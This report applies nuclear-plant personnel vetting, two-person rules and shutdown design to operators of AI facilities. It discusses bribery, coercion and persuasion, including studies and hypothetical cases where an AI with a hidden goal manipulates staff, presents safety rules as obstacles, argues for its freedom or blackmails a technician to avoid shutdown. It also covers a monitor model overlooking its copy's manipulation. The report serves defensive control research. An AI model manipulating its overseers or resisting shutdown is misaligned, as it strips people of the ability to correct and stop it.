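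A company might also want to test its staff, for example by having an actor offer an operator a bribe. Kelly said government investigators would normally need grounds for suspicion before running a sting on an employee, and that testing people at random would be highly unusual. He mentioned the cost, the employee's constitutional rights and the danger of inducing someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Those rights mainly restrain the government, so a private employer might have more freedom, but staff who suspect any approach could be a trick might trust the company less. Fake phishing emails are already routine, and Kelly had never heard of anyone losing a job for falling for one.

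### The dispute over foreign-born staff

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. According to Just Security, nothing in the settlement prevents similar action against later models.

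The legal basis for such controls is older than modern AI. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defense contractors and chip makers manage this with technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under what conditions.

The Just Security article recommends the same approach for AI companies. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watchlists. People who work with unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would be asked about regular travel, continuing contacts and financial ties abroad. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would undergo vetting close to that for a security clearance, along with continuous monitoring. In most cases, the outcome would depend on a person's conduct and connections,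 not on nationality alone.

The article's main argument is that American AI depends on immigrants. It cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. By another count, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. China is trying to recruit such people, so a ban meant to guard against China could send some of them there.

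The Information, a technology news site, reported that members of the administration had proposed keeping foreign employees away from the most advanced models, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. A supporter of such a ban could argue that vetting is too unreliable when one agent might copy a model worth billions of dollars. Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents, who are difficult to catch. A foreign government can also pressure an employee with a clean record by threatening relatives at home.

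Existing law treats some nationalities more strictly. According to Just Security, no general exception lets Chinese nationals see controlled commercial technology without a license, and the government's policy is to deny licenses for military technology. The article accepts that companies may have to exclude some staff from work such as testing whether a model can help design weapons.

A ban on foreign staff would be a crude way to screen for spies, since most of the recent spies in Herbig's study were born in the United States. A company that excluded every foreigner would still need to monitor its remaining staff. The study's count of spies doesn't show that foreign and native-born staff pose the same risk, because it doesn't account for how many of each had access to secrets. The talent figures measure the skilled staff companies would lose under a ban, not how well the proposed questions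 would identify a spy.

A citizenship requirement would restrict hiring less for the people who would control a data center's power than for AI researchers, because a facility needs only a few dozen dependable technicians and doesn't have to recruit the best researchers in the world. The requirement would also do little to protect against an AI system, which can approach a citizen as easily as a foreign national.

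### Which threat the vetting is meant to find

What investigators look for depends on whom they expect to recruit the insider. The documents differ on this:

| Source | Threat to guard against | What it would check or watch in staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Insiders in general | Unspecified screening; unusual activity |
| Anthropic | Malicious insiders, human or AI | Worrying behavior in development logs |
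| Delaney and colleagues | Insiders with a grievance, a cause or a foreign sponsor; misbehaving AI | Background, security violations and concerning behavior |
| Gekker and colleagues | Mainly foreign states that recruit insiders | Finances, foreign contacts, drug use, social media |
| Just Security | Transfer of technology to foreign states | Travel, contacts and financial ties abroad |

Several of these sources discuss the dangers of both AI systems and employees, but mostly treat them as separate problems. Delaney and colleagues, for example, divide the risks into AI systems that misbehave on their own and insiders who may be working with a foreign government or criminals. An AI system that recruits an employee belongs to both groups, and a company that assigned each group to a different team could overlook this case.

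OpenAI's framework defines losing control of a model to include conduct that would count as extortion if a person did it, which would cover an AI that blackmailed a technician. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but its examples are election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion, not pressure on one employee. It doesn't connect either risk to how the company screens or trains staff.

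A clearance investigator would ask an operator about foreign friends, trips abroad and unexplained income, but persuasion by an AI system could happen without any of them. If the system was the company's own model, the operator might talk to it every day as part of the job and have no outside contact to report.

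## Which nuclear measures would protect AI facility operators, and which would not

Most checks at a nuclear plant look for debts, crimes, drug use and mental disorders, so they would also miss an operator whose only suspicious contact is the company's own model. Other nuclear measures limit what any one person can do and can work even if nobody has noticed a problem. The table below rates the main measures against each route, counting lies as persuasion.

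| Nuclear measure | Bribery | Coercion | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Some help: it can reveal past theft or fraud | Little help: it can reveal some secrets, but not which relative someone might threaten | Almost none: people with clean records can hold any belief |
| Credit check | Some help: heavy debt makes a bribe more tempting | Little help: it can reveal a debt that a lender might exploit | None: debt has no clear link to openness to argument |
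| Psychological assessment | Little help: it looks for disorders, not greed | Little help: it may find people who cope badly with stress | Uncertain: it may find unusual dependence on others |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Little help: they exclude some people who need money for drugs | Some help: they bring one kind of secret into the open | Almost none: sober people also change their minds |
| Work-hour limits | None: a rested person still wants money | None: rest does not weaken a threat | Some help: a rested operator can check a claim more carefully |
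| Behavioral observation | Some help: colleagues may notice new spending or odd requests | Some help: colleagues may notice fear | Uncertain: an operator who feels no guilt may behave normally |
| Arrest reports and periodic rechecks | Little help: they may reveal new crimes or debts | Almost none: the victim of a threat has committed no crime | None: a change of mind leaves no record |
| Short access lists | Strong help: fewer people can sell access | Strong help: fewer people are worth threatening | Strong help: fewer people are worth persuading |
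| Two-person rule for approvals | Strong help: an outsider must pay two people | Strong help: an outsider must threaten two people, and either may call the police | Some help: one good argument may work on both |

### The contested ratings

The rating for drug tests against coercion could go either way. A worker whose employer already knows about a drug habit is harder to blackmail, but testing is also much of what makes the secret useful to a blackmailer. If a stranger films an operator smoking marijuana on vacation and threatens to send the video to the company, the threat works only because the company would care. Nuclear plants weaken this threat by letting people return after a first positive test if a professional judges them fit. An AI company that dismissed everyone for a first offense would make the threat stronger.

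*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence on whether a company could use a personality test to identify gullible applicants. In the experiment, AI models advised 120 people on four decisions, such as whom to hire and where to invest. For two of the decisions the AI had a hidden goal, and for one of those two it also received the person's personality scores and answers to questions about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This information did not significantly raise its success in any scenario, so the AI apparently couldn't use such scores to find a person's weaknesses. But the experiment did not test whether the scores identify people who are easy to persuade in general, and with so few participants it could have missed a moderate effect.

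Behavioral observation is the hardest measure to rate as a protection against persuasion. Some people who change their minds talk about it, as Blake Lemoine did at Google, and a colleague who hears an operator call the shutdown rule immoral can report it. But the colleague may agree with the operator. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system used inside a company wins over a whole team through many small conversations. The system might first earn trust by being useful, then present safety rules as obstacles to important work. Some staff might sincerely come to believe that it deserved its freedom. If this happened, nobody on the team would see anything odd, so at least some observers should come from outside the team and have no contact with the system.

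The case for work-hour limits rests on what engineers know about mistakes. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the NRC's handbook for analysts who study reactor incidents, lists fitness for duty, stress and available time among eight factors that can change the odds of human error. Accepting a false technical claim is one kind of error, and an operator at the end of a 16-hour shift is probably less likely to call a colleague to check a claim that an abrupt shutdown would damage the equipment.

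### Two approvers and the risk they share

Suppose that 50 operators can each approve a dangerous action, such as reconnecting an isolated AI system to the internet. An outsider approaches all of them, and each has a 1 percent chance of giving in. Nobody has measured this probability or the others used for operators below, so they are all illustrative. If the operators decide independently, the chance that at least one gives in is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50), up from 26 percent for the 30 technicians in the earlier example.

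Now suppose the company requires two particular operators to approve the action. The outsider's chance of getting both is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000.

That calculation assumes that each approver would be persuaded independently of the other. An AI system could easily break that assumption by sending both the same well-made argument at the same time.

Reactor engineers know this problem from backup equipment. A plant may install two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but if the same crew fits the same faulty seal to both, they may fail together. Analysts call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which the NRC handbook describes. The model divides each component's chance of failure, Q, into an independent part and a part due to causes that affect the whole group. Beta (β) is the shared fraction:

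Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

When a shared cause strikes, the model assumes that every member of the group fails. A pair can therefore fail through two separate failures or through a single shared one:

Chance that both fail ≈ [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

Suppose a tenth of each approver's 1 percent risk of failure comes from a shared cause, such as an AI that makes the same appeal to both. Both approvers would then fail for separate reasons (0.9 percent each) about 0.8 times in 10,000, and from the shared cause (0.1 percent) 10 times in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the approvers were fully independent. If half the risk came from a shared cause, both would fail about 50 times in 10,000, half as often as one person alone.

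A third approver would add little protection. If a tenth of the risk is shared, all three would still fail about 10 times in 10,000, because in this model a shared appeal works on every approver. In more detailed models, a shared cause can affect only some members of a group. If half of the shared appeals worked on only two of the three approvers, all three would fail about 5 times in 10,000.

Nuclear plants have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with more detailed ones, but according to the NRC handbook, it is still useful when data are scarce or a simple method is enough. For a pair, it uses the same parameters as the model that usually replaced it. Reactor analysts can estimate the shared fraction from equipment failure records, but AI companies have no such records of operators giving in, so one-tenth is a guess and the real fraction could be much larger.

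#### Keeping the approvers apart

A company would probably gain more from reducing the shared fraction than from adding approvers. The NRC handbook traces linked human errors to mindset, where someone's wrong picture of the situation also shapes later decisions. The link may weaken if different people make the later decision, if they work elsewhere, if enough time passes, or if new information makes them reconsider. Waiting until the shift changes may weaken it considerably, though a ten-minute gap may have no effect. Missing or misleading feedback strengthens the link.

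The second approver at an AI facility should therefore work in a different place, read measurements that the AI system cannot alter, and decide before hearing the first approver's reasons. The NRC groups components as likely to fail from the same cause when they are similar in features such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Two approvers with the same employer, training course and AI assistant may also fail from the same cause, so one of them could work for a regulator instead.

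Separation helps less against coercion, because an outsider can threaten two people at once, as the Northern Bank robbers did.

### Stops and approvals need opposite designs

A two-person rule suits approvals but would weaken a shutdown control. If two people must turn their keys to stop an AI system, an outsider needs to win over only one of them to keep it running. The table uses the same illustrative 1 percent chance of being won over for each of two operators.

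| Control | The control fails if | Failures if risks are independent | Failures if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either operator can stop the system | Both give in | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |
| Both must act to stop the system | At least one gives in | 199 in 10,000 | 189 in 10,000 |
| Either can approve a dangerous action | At least one gives in | 199 in 10,000 | 189 in 10,000 |
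| Both must approve a dangerous action | Both give in | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |

The gap grows with the number of people. If any of five operators on a shift could stop the system alone, and their failures were independent, the chance that all five would fail would be 1 in 10 billion, which is too low to be credible. The NRC handbook cites guidance that recommends a floor of 1 in 100,000 for a combination of human errors, although analysts may go lower if they have good reason to treat the errors as nearly independent. If a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance that all five would fail is about 1 in 1,000. If any of the same five could approve a dangerous action alone, the chance that at least one would give in is between 4 and 5 percent.

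Even when one person can trigger a shutdown, an operator can defeat it by doing nothing. A company could instead make the system's permission to run expire every hour unless two operators renewed it. After a shutdown order, the operators would let the permission lapse. An operator who failed to act would then help to stop the system, and an outsider who wanted to keep it running would need two operators to renew the permission, with a record of who they were. Many reactors use a similar principle. Electromagnets hold up the control rods, so if the power fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction.

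If an AI system is easy to stop, people will sometimes stop it by mistake or for money. A rival company could bribe one operator to interrupt an expensive training run. The owner could recover by restarting the run, and requiring two approvals for a restart would prevent one person from undoing a genuine stop by mistake or for a bribe. But if hospitals or power grids depended on the system, a sudden stop could hurt people, and its designers would need to provide a slower or partial shutdown.

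### Additions for AI facilities

Several measures that would matter at an AI facility are largely or entirely missing from the nuclear vetting rules, which were developed before machines could hold a conversation.

#### Less private contact with the AI

Dassanayake and colleagues propose that companies monitor conversations between staff and AI systems, control how information passes between them, and help staff resist manipulation. Staff who control the power supply do not need private chats with the AI system they may have to stop, so a company could start by removing those chats. These staff could use a different, simpler assistant, and any message from the main system could go to a shared screen that two people read.

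Martin and Mercer suggest that people may over-trust a model that is right most of the time, and so miss one very damaging lie. An operator who had received a year of accurate maintenance advice from an AI assistant might not question its false warning about the cooling system.

The experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues gives some idea of the risk when an operator deals with an AI alone. When participants faced an AI with a hidden goal by themselves, they made the decision that served its goal 65.4 percent of the time. When a second AI read the conversation and privately warned them about apparent manipulation, that fell to 30.4 percent. The second AI was a weaker model, and it could neither block messages nor read the first one's private reasoning. In one scenario, a coding assistant sought access to the participant's entire home directory, which is fairly close to the kind of request an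 operator might receive, and the warnings cut its success rate by 39 percentage points.

The warnings also did harm. When the adviser had no hidden goal, they lowered its success in guiding people to an appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the hiring scenario, the second AI too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. An operator who hears many false alarms may start to ignore every alarm. The participants were online volunteers making simulated decisions, so the size of the benefit at a real facility is unknown.

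Limits on contact outside work would be harder to justify and enforce. During the Second World War, Los Alamos staff had to report any contact outside their normal social and work circles, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted in the article, doubted that top engineers would accept such isolation when they could join a startup. Operators might accept a narrower rule, such as telling the company if they use the same model at home for companionship. The company would have to promise not to punish honest answers.

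#### Practice in resisting manipulation

Short warnings and tutorials have reduced AI persuasion in experiments, and practice might do more. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies William McGuire's 1961 theory, based on an analogy with vaccination, that people who meet a weakened argument build defenses against stronger ones. The paper cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover. That would be valuable here, since no trainer can predict everything an AI might say.

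An operator could practice against an AI that tries to talk them out of pressing the stop button, then review the conversation with a trainer. The paper's claim that experiencing manipulation works better than learning about it supports this approach, but part of its evidence comes from a campaign that showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The audience's size does not show how well viewers resisted manipulation afterwards, and recognizing a trick in a video is much easier than refusing a plausible request at work. Operators who have pressed the button many times in drills may also hesitate less when they need to stop a real system.

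#### Reporting an approach without penalty

The Tesla employee reported the attempted bribe early, but other people wait. An operator might exchange messages with a friendly stranger for two weeks, accept an expensive dinner and only then learn what the stranger wants. If the operator would lose their badge for reporting the contact, the stranger can threaten to reveal the dinner.

A company could promise that no operator will lose pay or their job for reporting an approach, even if they report it late, as long as they have not yet done any harm. It might still take the operator off shutdown duty while it investigates. The penalty-free determination of fitness at nuclear plants is a useful precedent.

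Some people might abuse the promise by keeping a bribe and reporting it only when they fear discovery. Requiring them to hand over the money would reduce that temptation. The company would also learn from the reports how often outsiders try to bribe staff, which it cannot learn from drug test records. If companies shared this information on the same day, as nuclear plants share damaging information about badge holders, other facilities would be warned about an outsider who had failed at one.

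#### Rotating pairs

The 1 in 10,000 figure for two independent approvers applies only if the company chooses the pair. If any two of the 50 operators can team up, the outsider has about a 9 percent chance of finding at least two who are willing.

Random assignment makes it harder for two compromised operators to work together. If the company draws two names for each shift and exactly two of the 50 are compromised, the chance that both are on duty for a given shift is 1 in 1,225. With three shifts a day, they would still have a better than even chance of sharing at least one shift in a year. Random assignment protects well against an outsider who needs their help on a particular night, such as the night of a shutdown order, but poorly against one who can wait. Announcing the pairs late would give an outsider who waits less time to prepare for the shared shift.

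Frequent rotation also weakens behavioral observation, because colleagues have less time to get to know one another. A company could change the pairs within a stable workforce instead of constantly bringing in new people.

#### Help with debts and threats

Part 26 requires nuclear plants to offer an employee assistance program that provides counseling and referrals for personal problems. An AI company could also offer emergency loans without telling employees' managers. Repeat credit checks would then serve mainly to find people who need help, and staff would have less reason to hide their debts. The Brazilian technician allegedly sold his login for a few thousand reais. Even a modest loan could exceed a bribe of that size, although nobody knows whether one would have changed his mind.

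An operator under threat needs protection quickly, so the company could arrange police contacts and temporary housing for families in advance. It could also give operators a code word that stops the system while they appear to cooperate. Controls that prevent any single operator from keeping the system running would also help, because an outsider would gain much less by threatening one operator's child.

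### Objections to borrowing from nuclear plants

#### Vetting files could help a blackmailer

Investigators who look into people's secrets have to write them down, and those records can be stolen. In 2014 and 2015, attackers stole files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which provided background investigations for federal agencies. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence puts the number of people whose investigation records were stolen at 21.5 million. The records included whether applicants had consulted anyone about their mental health, used illegal drugs, abused alcohol or had money problems.

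The files also covered 1.8 million non-applicants, mostly spouses or partners who lived with an applicant, according to an OPM count quoted in *OPM Data Breach*, a page from the Homeland Security Digital Library. A file of this kind would help someone planning to threaten an operator's family.

OPM learned in March 2014 that someone was taking data from its network, and it watched the intruder to find out more. In May, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials and created a hidden way back in. OPM expelled the first intruder without knowing about the second. Clearance files were stolen from July 2014 to March 2015, and OPM didn't discover the breach until April 2015. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the data would stay useful to China until the people in the files "age off".

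An AI system skilled at hacking could attempt a similar theft, so a company should collect and keep less personal information. For 50 operators, it could hold the sensitive notes on paper or on a computer with no network connection. Once the reviewing official has decided, it could destroy the notes where the law allows and keep only the decision and a short reason. The company would lose some ability to compare a person's answers over time, and it would need to show a rejected applicant the evidence before destroying it.

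The breach is a stronger argument against large central databases than against vetting itself. ODNI's account includes no case of someone using the files for blackmail, though successful blackmail would usually stay secret. Telling an employer a secret also weakens a threat to reveal it to the employer, but not a threat to tell a spouse.

#### The monitor may also be an AI

A large facility produces more logs and messages than people can read, so companies will probably use AI to search them, as Anthropic already plans to do. If the monitoring AI is a copy of the model it watches, a flaw that leads the model to manipulate an operator could also lead the monitor to overlook the manipulation.

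Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviewed AI tools that could help nuclear sites check identities, assess trustworthiness, observe behavior, detect impairment, control access and track nuclear material. The laboratory published their report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, in May 2026. Such tools can run around the clock and find patterns scattered across several systems. But the researchers say that organizations should not use AI to predict who will become an insider. There are too few known cases to train or test a model properly, and a false accusation can ruin someone's career.

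Baweja and colleagues would let AI gather information for human evaluators, who would make the decision. They accept that human review is a limited safeguard, since people often rely on AI output even when it is wrong. Each new tool also gives attackers something else to tamper with, and a model trained on personnel files could reveal parts of them.

An AI facility could avoid some of these problems by using the software to monitor the AI's messages instead of the staff. If the software flags a sentence as manipulative, a person can read it and judge, which isn't possible with a score for an operator's overall trustworthiness. Baweja and colleagues similarly distinguish software that finds a specific problem in a record, which someone can verify, from software that produces a general risk score.

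The company could also buy the monitor from another developer, keep it on a network that the main system cannot reach, and test it with planted messages, much as nuclear plants send disguised samples to drug laboratories. The monitor should be able to raise an alarm but not to cancel one. Wachowiak and colleagues found that a weaker model can be a useful monitor. In their study with human participants, the monitor and manipulator were both Google models. They also ran simulations in which AI models played the users, testing weaker monitors from seven model families against manipulators from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These experiments measured how well a monitor counters manipulation, not whether one AI would deliberately protect another.

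#### Employers may screen out people who would refuse orders

A company that vets its own operators may come to prefer people who follow instructions. If an operator stopped a profitable training run because of an alarm that turned out to be false, an official at the next review could call this poor judgment and withdraw the operator's access. After a few such cases, the remaining operators would be people who wait for a manager's permission before stopping a run. If the managers wanted to keep the AI system running illegally, or had come under the system's influence, vetting would have removed the staff most likely to stop them.

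A legal rule could bar companies from holding a good-faith stop against an operator. It could also let rejected operators appeal to the regulator, whereas the nuclear access rule requires only a review inside the company. Governments could license each operator, as the NRC licenses reactor operators, so that operators would answer to the government as well as to their employer. These measures would not help if the government itself wanted obedient staff.

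An AI facility needs operators who will carry out a stop order from any authorized source and will refuse to keep the system running without proper approval. Willingness to refuse is not a good test on its own, because an operator who resists every order might also resist a lawful order to stop. An announced drill could test both behaviors directly by having someone playing a senior manager tell the operator to ignore a stop order. The operator would pass by stopping the system anyway.

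#### Vetted staff may not know when to intervene

Vetting can show at most that an operator means well. The NRC handbook uses the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example of operators who had ample time to act, in this case many hours, and still made mistakes. According to guidance the handbook cites, the chance that a reactor crew fails at a task during an incident typically lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000.

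Suppose an AI facility operator has a 5 percent chance of not recognizing that the system must stop, and a separate 1 percent chance of having given in to an outsider. The operator would then fail to stop it about 6 percent of the time. Perfect vetting would reduce that to 5 percent, while halving the recognition mistakes would reduce it to about 3.5 percent. With these numbers, a company would gain more from better training and clearer signals than from any improvement in vetting.

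The NRC handbook lists conditions that can justify a very low estimate of human error. Staff must be well practiced in the response and have plenty of time for it. They also need many signs that they have to act, procedures that lead them to check whether the response worked, and few distractions. Reactor crews can watch temperature and pressure, but an AI system that is deceiving its owners may show nothing comparable, so operators asked to judge its intentions would lack several of these conditions.

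A written list of triggers would make the operators' job easier. It could require them to stop the system whenever a regulator orders it, a monitoring feed fails or an unapproved network connection appears, and to investigate afterwards. They would then need to verify an order or an event instead of winning an argument with the AI. Since the AI might forge a message cancelling the order, two people should have to confirm any cancellation through a separate channel. Someone would still have to decide when to issue the order, and vetting the operators does not improve that decision.
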